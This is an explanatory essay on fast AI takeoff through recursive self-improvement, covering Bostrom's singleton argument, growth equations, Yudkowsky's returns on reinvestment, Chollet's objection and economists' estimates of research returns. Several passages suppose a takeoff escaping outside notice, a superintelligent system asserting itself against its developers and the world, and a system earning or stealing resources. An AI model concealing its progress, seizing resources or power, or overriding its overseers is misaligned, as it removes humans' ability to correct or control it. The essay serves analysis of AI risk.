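# Fast AI takeoff through recursive self-improvement, and whether it could produce a singleton before others notice

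## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence goes from roughly the ability of one person to far beyond the combined ability of humanity within minutes, hours or days. The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to go through a fast takeoff might get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. It could then become a singleton, a single agency with the final say over the world. He added that a fast enough takeoff could be over before anyone outside the project noticed.

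The argument is a forecast, as no fast AI takeoff has happened. It consists of several conditional claims, and different critics often reject different ones.

### From Good to Bostrom

Most later versions of the argument start from a passage in the mathematician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good favoured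 building such a machine early, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so.

The three-sentence passage skips a step. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument works only if the designing can be repeated, so that a first AI creates a second, the second a third, and so on. The passage also contains no estimate of how long this would take and no mention of rival machines or who ends up in charge.

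Bostrom supplied the political half of the argument in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note written in 2005 and published the following year. It named the end state and sketched a route to it. An agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (proposed manufacturing that builds products by placing atoms or molecules precisely), then use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two halves. Chapter 4 covers how fast a machine might improve, chapter 5 whether the leader would pull away from its rivals, and chapter 6 how a superintelligent system might turn its abilities into control. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

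### Six claims that can fail separately

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems contribute to the improvement of AI systems.
2. Their contribution makes progress accelerate.
3. One project gets far ahead of all the others.
4. Its lead in AI becomes power over the rest of the world.
5. The process escapes outside notice until it is too late to stop.
6. The holder of that power forms a singleton.

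AI already contributes to AI research. Ord lists early cases, including a 2016 project in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 project in which it designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. But AI can contribute to research without accelerating it. Ord deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include loops that only speed up progress by some multiple and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out, so someone can accept that AI will build AI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

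The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio once gave a reason to expect no intelligence explosion. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, quotes him as suspecting that AI faces a wall of "exponentially growing complexities" that may limit human intelligence too. Bengio noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He called this a guess, and has since co-written a more alarmed assessment with 21 others, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible.

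Acceleration could also happen without a runaway leader. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also quotes, argues that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Innovation comes from all over the economy, and Hanson could see no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. On that view, the whole field might speed up together, with the leaders staying in roughly the same order.

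A project with a large lead in AI might gain few other advantages from it. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. An organisation that could take control might also choose not to. Bostrom's example is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, but did not use it to found a world state.

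Escaping notice would keep governments and rivals from stepping in, though a perfectly hidden project could still fail for technical reasons. A singleton could also form in full public view if nobody were able to prevent it. Evidence that a takeoff would be visible therefore counts against the version of the argument that relies on concealment, but it leaves open whether those watching could do anything.

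Each claim depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. A reader who gives each of the six claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, the figure is about 74 per cent. Neither figure is the overall probability of a singleton, which could also arise without AI.

### What counts as a singleton

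Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, it can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition of a singleton is broad enough to include both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if nothing else were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, as would a human mind that had been copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, the cultures and values together would count as an "agency" in Bostrom's loose sense. So would a self-enforcing moral code whose followers favoured one another until everyone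 else found it worthwhile to join.

A singleton can contain enormous variety, much as a liberal democracy contains people who want different things. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to guarantee security or a few other background conditions. All singletons are able to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

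Bostrom treats the concept as neutral. A singleton could prevent wars between its members, but if it went bad there would be no outside society to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a model for reform. He also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, mainly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This reasoning extrapolates from a trend over thousands of years and does not depend on the argument about AI.

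"Singleton" is such a broad term that it is easy to misread. A reader who hears that AI might lead to a singleton still doesn't know whether people would be free in it, or even alive. The takeoff argument concerns only the cases in which one project imposes a singleton on everyone else. In those cases, according to Bostrom, the people who run the project might direct the superintelligence, or the system might assert itself against them as well as the rest of the world.

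### The takeoff curve

To describe takeoff speed, Bostrom plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced AI system against time. The graph has two horizontal lines. The lower is the human baseline, the effective capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in a developed country. The upper is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He fixes both at their 2014 level, so the lines don't move if people later become more capable.

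The takeoff begins when the system reaches approximate parity with the human baseline. It ends at what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the civilization baseline. The system therefore matches humanity as a whole partway through the takeoff, and it may keep improving after the takeoff ends.

During the climb the system may also pass the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its improvement. Until then, most of the improvement comes from the project's engineers and from any outside research the project can use. After the crossover, any gain in the system's ability adds directly to the effort that produces the next gain, and this is where Bostrom expects growth to become explosive.

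One project may not be able to reach the crossover. In *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online discussion of the chapter, one participant accepted that a promising project would attract more effort but thought this very far from showing that it could rival the whole world as a source of useful inputs. Effort going into particular technologies rises all the time without any such result. The commenter also complained that the chapter doesn't estimate where the crossover lies, which is fair, since Bostrom marks it on the curve without giving a number.

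The vertical axis is also a problem, because a graph with one line treats capability as a single quantity, and real systems are uneven. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it does so generally. They also report that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Because such a system is above the human baseline in some respects and below it in others, two careful observers could date the start of a takeoff years apart. Bostrom grants that no familiar measure would help, writing that if someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do.

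### Three speeds, and what "explosion" means in 2026

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long they last. He cares about duration mainly because it determines what people could do in the meantime.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties and build ways to enforce them |
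| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, with too little time to develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, carry out simple actions that someone planned in advance |

The boundaries are rough, since a takeoff lasting weeks falls between the classes here but counts as fast a chapter later. Bostrom concedes that a fast or moderate takeoff has no historical precedent. The nearest parallels are the Agricultural Revolution, which took millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took centuries. He still argues that a takeoff, if it comes, will probably be explosive. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. His argument is based on the ratio of the effort put into improving a system to the difficulty of improving it.

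Writers today use different words for overlapping ideas, which causes confusion. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In one of their illustrative calculations, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold over about a year and a half. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff that lasts months is moderate, so their definition could cover a fast takeoff only through the phrase "or less".

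The two scales also measure different things. Bostrom's measures the time it takes to get from one person's ability to far beyond everyone's. The other measures how much progress speeds up and has no fixed endpoint, so five years of progress could arrive in six months and then stop well short of superintelligence. Older usage was closer to Bostrom's. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "intelligence explosion" for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead emphasizes the pace of change, and challenges that arrive much faster than human institutions can handle by deliberation and trial and error.

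Evidence for an explosion in the 2026 sense is therefore not yet evidence for a takeoff that is complete within a day. This difference matters for concealment, because Bostrom's remark that nobody need notice anything unusual applies to fast takeoffs. For a takeoff lasting months, he relied on insiders keeping a secret, which depends more on people and organisations than on machines.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

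The date of a takeoff is separate from its speed. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect it to reach superintelligence in an afternoon, or could expect human-level AI next year and then decades of gradual improvement.

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, a forecast the writer Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. No such machine was built by the century's end. This is evidence against Good's ability to predict dates, but not against his reasoning about what such a machine would do. Bostrom avoided the risk of a similar error by not claiming that a breakthrough was near.

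Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If correct, these extrapolations indicate when a powerful feedback loop might begin, but not how fast AI would improve afterwards.

The date when human-level AI arrives and the speed of the takeoff can still be connected through their causes. Bostrom imagines that human-level AI arrives late because programmers lack one key insight for a long time while they develop everything else it needs. Once they find it, the system might leap from below human level to far above it. The long wait would then be part of the reason the takeoff was fast, so years of disappointing progress would be a poor reason to expect a slow takeoff.

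## How self-improvement could accelerate

The case for an explosive takeoff starts from a simple equation, which Bostrom writes like this:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A system gets smarter quickly if it receives a lot of skilled effort, is easy to improve, or both.

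Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. Until then, no observation could contradict it, because recalcitrance can be set to whatever value makes the two sides equal. The equation is still useful because it separates the question of how much effort will go into improving the system from the question of how the difficulty of improving it will change.

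Bostrom expects projects to hire more researchers and buy more computing power once the system looks promising. This may help less than he expects. Brundage cites research by Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that funding a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The bigger change comes after the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do.

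### Four ways the loop can run

If the system does all the work of improving itself, and the effort it can supply is proportional to its intelligence (I), then its growth depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes.

If recalcitrance stays constant, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. In symbols, dI/dt = kI, where I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it changes, and k is a constant. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, so every doubling takes the same time.

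If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra effort, and growth is linear. A system could then do all of its own research and get better at it indefinitely, but only at a constant rate.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, a more intelligent system can supply more effort, and each unit of effort achieves more. Then dI/dt = kI², so a system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. Its next doubling requires twice the gain, so it takes half as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months and the third takes six weeks. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … approaches 12 without exceeding it, so I passes every finite level before the end of month 12.

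The table below adds a case in which recalcitrance rises more slowly than I. In every row the first doubling takes six months.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Type of growth | Next two doublings | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = kI² | Hyperbolic | 3 months, 1.5 months | Just under 12 months |
| Constant | dI/dt = kI | Exponential | 6 months, 6 months | About 5 years |
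| Rises as √I | dI/dt = k√I | Quadratic | 8.5 months, 12 months | About 37 years |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = k | Linear | 12 months, 24 months | About 500 years |

All four systems improve themselves, and they would be hard to tell apart during the first six months. Someone who claims that AI will improve AI has therefore said very little about takeoff speed unless they also make a claim about recalcitrance.

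In Bostrom's worked example, people keep working on the system after the crossover. He assumes that before the crossover, roughly constant outside effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, about the historical rate for computer hardware and software combined. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and he supposes that it keeps falling this way. Capacity then doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover and has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, when the curve reaches infinity.

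Bostrom offers this example only as an illustration, but it depends heavily on the assumption of constant effort. Ord notes that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys, has taken more and more labour. If effort was growing all along, recalcitrance was falling more slowly than the example requires, and may even have been rising.

### What the infinity means

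A curve that reaches infinity at a finite time has a mathematical singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. Researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality first, and Bostrom says his own example would do so near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

A model can be wrong about the end of a process and still right about an earlier part. Exponential growth describes a young population well until overcrowding slows it down. A hyperbolic curve would probably fail sooner, but it could describe growth across a huge range of ability before then. If the first doubling takes six months, the curve reaches infinity at month 12. The system reaches ten times its starting level about five weeks before that, and a thousand times about nine hours before. If some limit stops it at ten times, nothing dramatic happens in month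 12. The model must stop applying by the date of the infinity, but we can't infer from that date how capable the system will be by then.

### Why improvement might get easier near human level

Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise. Bostrom compares it to the difficulty of a jigsaw puzzle. The corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easier again because there are fewer places left to put them. A long period of slow progress might therefore come just before a fast one.

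He gives several reasons why AI might become easier to improve at around the human level. One is that a single missing insight may be holding AI back. He also describes a system with two parts, one that uses specialised techniques and one that can reason generally. While the general part is weaker, improving it doesn't improve the system's results. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system suddenly starts improving at the general part's pace, even though nobody is working any harder.

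Bostrom cites a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that people may misjudge the scale of intelligence. The gap between a dull person and Einstein, which seems enormous to us, may be tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI might therefore seem stupid for years and then cross the whole human range in a month.

These arguments are weaker than they first appear. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* observed that the two-part system and the misjudged scale explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why recalcitrance would be low. Only the missing insight gives a reason for it to be low. The participant thought such insights rarely have large effects, and that the same argument would apply equally to any other research project.

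Bostrom also gives reasons to expect rapid improvement that don't depend on finding better algorithms. If human-level software arrives when computing power is plentiful, its owner can immediately run many more copies, or run them faster. He calls this a hardware overhang. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a system that first ran on a personal computer, and custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred.

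There could be a content overhang too. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but so fast that it gets through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Suppose it starts out roughly equal to a human adult, because its speed and memory make up for how little it knows. After reading the library, it would know more than any person and think far faster.

Both overhangs require developers to have left an easy improvement unused. In the same online discussion, a participant asked why a machine that could read so quickly wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Someone replied that less capable systems might be unable to read at all, but admitted that this leaves the question of why the ability would arrive so suddenly. Another suggestion was that a human-level system could earn or steal resources its developers lacked,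 which would matter more to a few people in a basement than to a government project.

The sceptic was largely right about content. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of internet text from the start, so these models had taken in far more than any person could read, long before they could do a researcher's job. They may still have a lot to learn from experiments and private data, but most of the gain Bostrom expected from a few weeks of reading has already happened. The hardware overhang depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. Bostrom accepted that this system might come from a large project running on expensive supercomputers, which would be hard to scale up cheaply.

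The ease of copying and editing software is harder to dismiss. Brundage lists both among the advantages Bostrom sees in digital minds. Unlike a human worker, a digital mind can be copied, reset and run at different speeds. If one copy learns a skill, its owner can give the skill to all the others without training each one. Programmers can also change part of a digital mind, measure what happens and undo the change, which nobody can do with a brain.

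A one-off gain can't keep an explosion going for long, but it could push a system past the crossover. Whether growth then continues depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as a form of investment. An AI can use its intelligence to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which then make it more intelligent. He calls the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment, and argues that the debate over fast takeoff depends on how large it is.

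If a designer's ability rises by 10 points, and this lets it build a successor with another 5, which in turn adds 2.5, and so on, halving each time, the improvements go on forever but never total more than 20 points. If each improvement leads to an equal one, ability rises by the same amount each round, and if each leads to a larger one, progress accelerates. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the equal case the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that a designer can build.

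Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons that could split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons per old neutron, k, was 1.0006, and neutron levels doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

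That reaction grew slowly because it needed the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same value of k, its level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the example shows that a chain reaction's speed depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.

He then describes three positions:

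- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each additional step in performance, so the return on an amount of work w might be only its logarithm. A million units of work would then return 6 units (using logarithms to base 10), and reinvesting those 6 units would raise the return to about 6.000003. Self-improvement would stop almost as soon as it started.
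- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy is full of intelligent people reinvesting what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI might raise the growth rate gradually, with no single system contributing more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky loosely attributes this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
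- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** One system finds improvements it can make quickly, such as rewriting its own code or getting access to far more servers, and reinvests the gains before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues from human evolution that better minds don't require exponentially more effort, since our ancestors did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also points out that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in bigger brains or faster neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent.

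Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified" in this short form. It also concerns how hard brains were for natural selection to improve, which may have little to do with how hard AI is for AI to improve. The point about reinvestment is better, because it gives us a good reason not to assume that an AI's growth will look like past economic growth, though it doesn't show that k would be above 1. Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem and asks each side to write down the return curve it assumes, so that historical evidence could prove some of them wrong.

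### The time each round takes

Generation time, Ord's term for the length of a round of improvement, is central to his 2026 analysis. Equations such as dI/dt = kI² omit it because they treat improvement as continuous, but somebody has to finish building a better AI before it can help build the next one.

If each round of self-improvement takes a fixed amount of time, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The rule that produces a hyperbola in continuous time produces a double exponential in separate steps, which is extremely fast but always finite. Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period.

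The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast on the new machines, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would reach infinity at the end of year four.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero like this. By his account, replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. Redesigning a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps, can take seconds. But a system that rewrites only its scaffold improves a small part of what makes it good at research. It would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the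 underlying model changed too.

Bostrom suggests that a system's intelligence might double in seconds in some scenarios, if the gains come from better algorithms or from unused hardware or content. A loop that includes months of training can't run that fast. For a takeoff to be over in a day, gains that don't require long training would have to be enough on their own, or the system would first have to make training dramatically faster.

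Ord finds it more plausible that progress goes through a sequence of phases than that it grows to infinity. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. AI then shortens the rounds of improvement, and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and it finally levels off as the system approaches a ceiling.

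The ceiling could be far below perfect intelligence. Silicon chips might reach their limits, neural networks might be a poor design compared with the best possible one, or the training data might lack information about important subjects. The process could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it. A simple power-law equation can't show diminishing returns stopping improvement completely, but Ord attributes this to the equation's form, not to anything about AI. Adding a term that starts small and later grows to cancel the gains makes the curve level off.

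An explosion is therefore hard to recognise from its early stages. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite, even though its early growth looks like the start of a run to infinity. Ord accepts measurements of accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion, because one may or may not follow.

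He also warns that a finite rate of progress is not in itself reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. According to Chollet, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that the environment is currently the bottleneck and that most human intelligence is in civilization rather than in individual brains. If so, improving an AI's "brain" without changing the rest of the system would achieve little.

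Chollet also argues that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His example is science, which uses its discoveries to make more but runs into growing friction. According to the technology news site Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep advancing linearly, as he thinks science does. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise about as fast as optimization power.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower that lets its owners reshape their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that computers had recently become much better at Go very quickly without self-improvement, so a rapid gain in ability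 doesn't need a recursive loop.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized another part of the essay, Chollet's use of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimization problem. Aaronson considers this trivial, and it has little relevance to AI research, whose problems are far from random.

The claim that intelligence sits largely in civilization also seems to me to support both sides of the argument about self-improvement, since an AI can use the same libraries, tools and institutions that people do. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things such as tools. Human brains have changed little in recorded history, while human techne has grown enormously. This supports Chollet's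 view that surroundings matter, but it also shows how much a mind can gain by improving them.

Chollet's argument about friction is more serious, because science has become harder in many fields and AI research could too. But the scientists in his example could never upgrade their own brains, a weakness Yudkowsky also identified in evidence from economic history. We can't tell from the history of science alone whether that ability would overcome the friction.

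### Intelligence as more than one quantity

Every equation so far treats intelligence as a single number. To measure it that way, researchers would have to agree on which abilities count and how much weight each should get. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's neglect of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument. Hanson raises a related objection, that there is no one place to improve intelligence.

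Ord points out that even if they did, they would still need to decide what numbers to assign. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so choosing a different scale could move the same system from one row of the table above to another.

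Some conclusions hold despite this problem. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so Ord's test for an infinity gives the same answer on both scales. The test can give a different answer if one of the measures has an upper bound. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes could rise to infinity, but this would only mean that it gets 100 per cent of a certain kind of task right. It might still be unable to learn continually or have original ideas.

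The argument for acceleration doesn't need a single measure of intelligence, as long as the abilities that AI research requires can improve one another. Several recent models replace intelligence with computational efficiency, the amount of work an AI can do on a given amount of hardware. If its efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then improve efficiency further. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current AI designs good at everything, especially tasks where answers can't be cleanly judged automatically.

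## Whether diminishing returns or scarce computing power would stop the acceleration

Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly, but economists have long measured something close to it, namely how much research each further improvement in a technology takes. Several of them have applied their standard model of research to the loop in which more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest version of the model, one number, the returns to research effort (r), determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

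### How the model works

Let A be software efficiency, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. If both start at 1, the model assumes that

A = E^r

Doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and raises it by only about 41 per cent if r is 0.5.

While humans do the research, the pace of progress depends mostly on how quickly companies hire. Under full automation, the supply of research effort becomes proportional to efficiency (A), because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

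Suppose r is 1.5. To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59. The next doubling needs the same proportional increase from a higher base, so it takes 1.59 times as much new work. But there are now twice as many researchers, so each doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or 79 per cent, as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much new work as the one before, and twice as many researchers take 19 per cent longer to finish. If r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, and progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

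In symbols, if efficiency initially grows at rate g, its growth rate after automation is g × A^(1−1/r). When r is above 1, the pace rises tenfold after

0.9r ÷ ((r − 1)g) years

The table below uses an initial rate of threefold a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Gain in efficiency by then |
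|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | Never | – |
| 1 | 100% | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 89% | 4.9 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 79% | 2.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 72% | 1.7 years | About 130-fold |

The last column matters because software can't improve forever. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. If r is 1.2, reaching a tenfold pace uses up six of them, so at the bottom of their range progress would reach its limit just as it hit that pace. If r is 1.9, software would still have plenty of room to improve.

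### Why Chan and colleagues expect a faster acceleration

Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and get a tenfold acceleration in about 1.5 years. This is shorter than any time in the table because of two assumptions in their supplement.

Their calculation averages estimates from three fields of AI, which gives an r of about 1.39. With growth of threefold a year, the formula above would put the tenfold pace about 35 months away. But they assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly training is becoming more efficient, while in the threefold example it takes almost seven. This change alone reduces the time to the tenfold pace from 35 months to 23.

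The rest of the gap comes from how Chan and colleagues treat researchers working at the same time. In the simple model, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Chan and colleagues use an exponent of 1.40, so twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This brings the answer down to 17 months, which they round to a year and a half.

That exponent is hard to defend. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) excludes exponents above 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues list the same duplication among the reasons to expect diminishing returns. Without the high exponent, their other assumptions give a tenfold pace in just under two years.

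Both calculations also assume that progress starts from today's pace when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the supplement that the research workforce would be much larger by then. They calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). If a day of research takes about 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ now.

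The model is probably wrong about either the start of the process or what comes after it. If millions of extra researchers helped a lot, progress would jump as soon as automation was complete, and every time in the table would be shorter. If they helped very little, there would be no clear reason to expect that doubling their number again would double the pace. Which part is wrong depends largely on which resources the new researchers would lack.

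### How well researchers know r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For each field, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency with the number of papers published. Their central estimate of r was 1.26 for computer vision (90 per cent credible interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

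A count of papers is a poor measure of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill admit. For example, modern language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to computer vision research. Counting only language papers misses that research, but adding every vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language models.

They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. They weighted computing power at about two-thirds of research effort and staff at one-third. On these figures, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, giving an r of about 0.96, compared with almost 1.9 from their first method for the same technology. The second method leaves out academic research, whose resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would probably raise r.

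The best data come from computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess programs at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but not significantly so in the statistical sense. The loop would therefore be most likely to fizzle out in chess, although chess programs may tell us little about language models.

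Other errors could make these estimates of r too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have been possible only because of this growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also measure how efficiently companies can train AI, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently companies can run it.

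Even a perfect estimate of r from past data might mislead us. Economists designed the model for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The model also has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

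### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

Testing many AI research ideas requires training models, which takes computing power that a software-only explosion doesn't supply. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress however much there is of the other.

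In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but by less than if computing power grew with them. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of computing power would cut every estimate of r by about two-thirds. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.63. None of their central estimates would then support an explosion.

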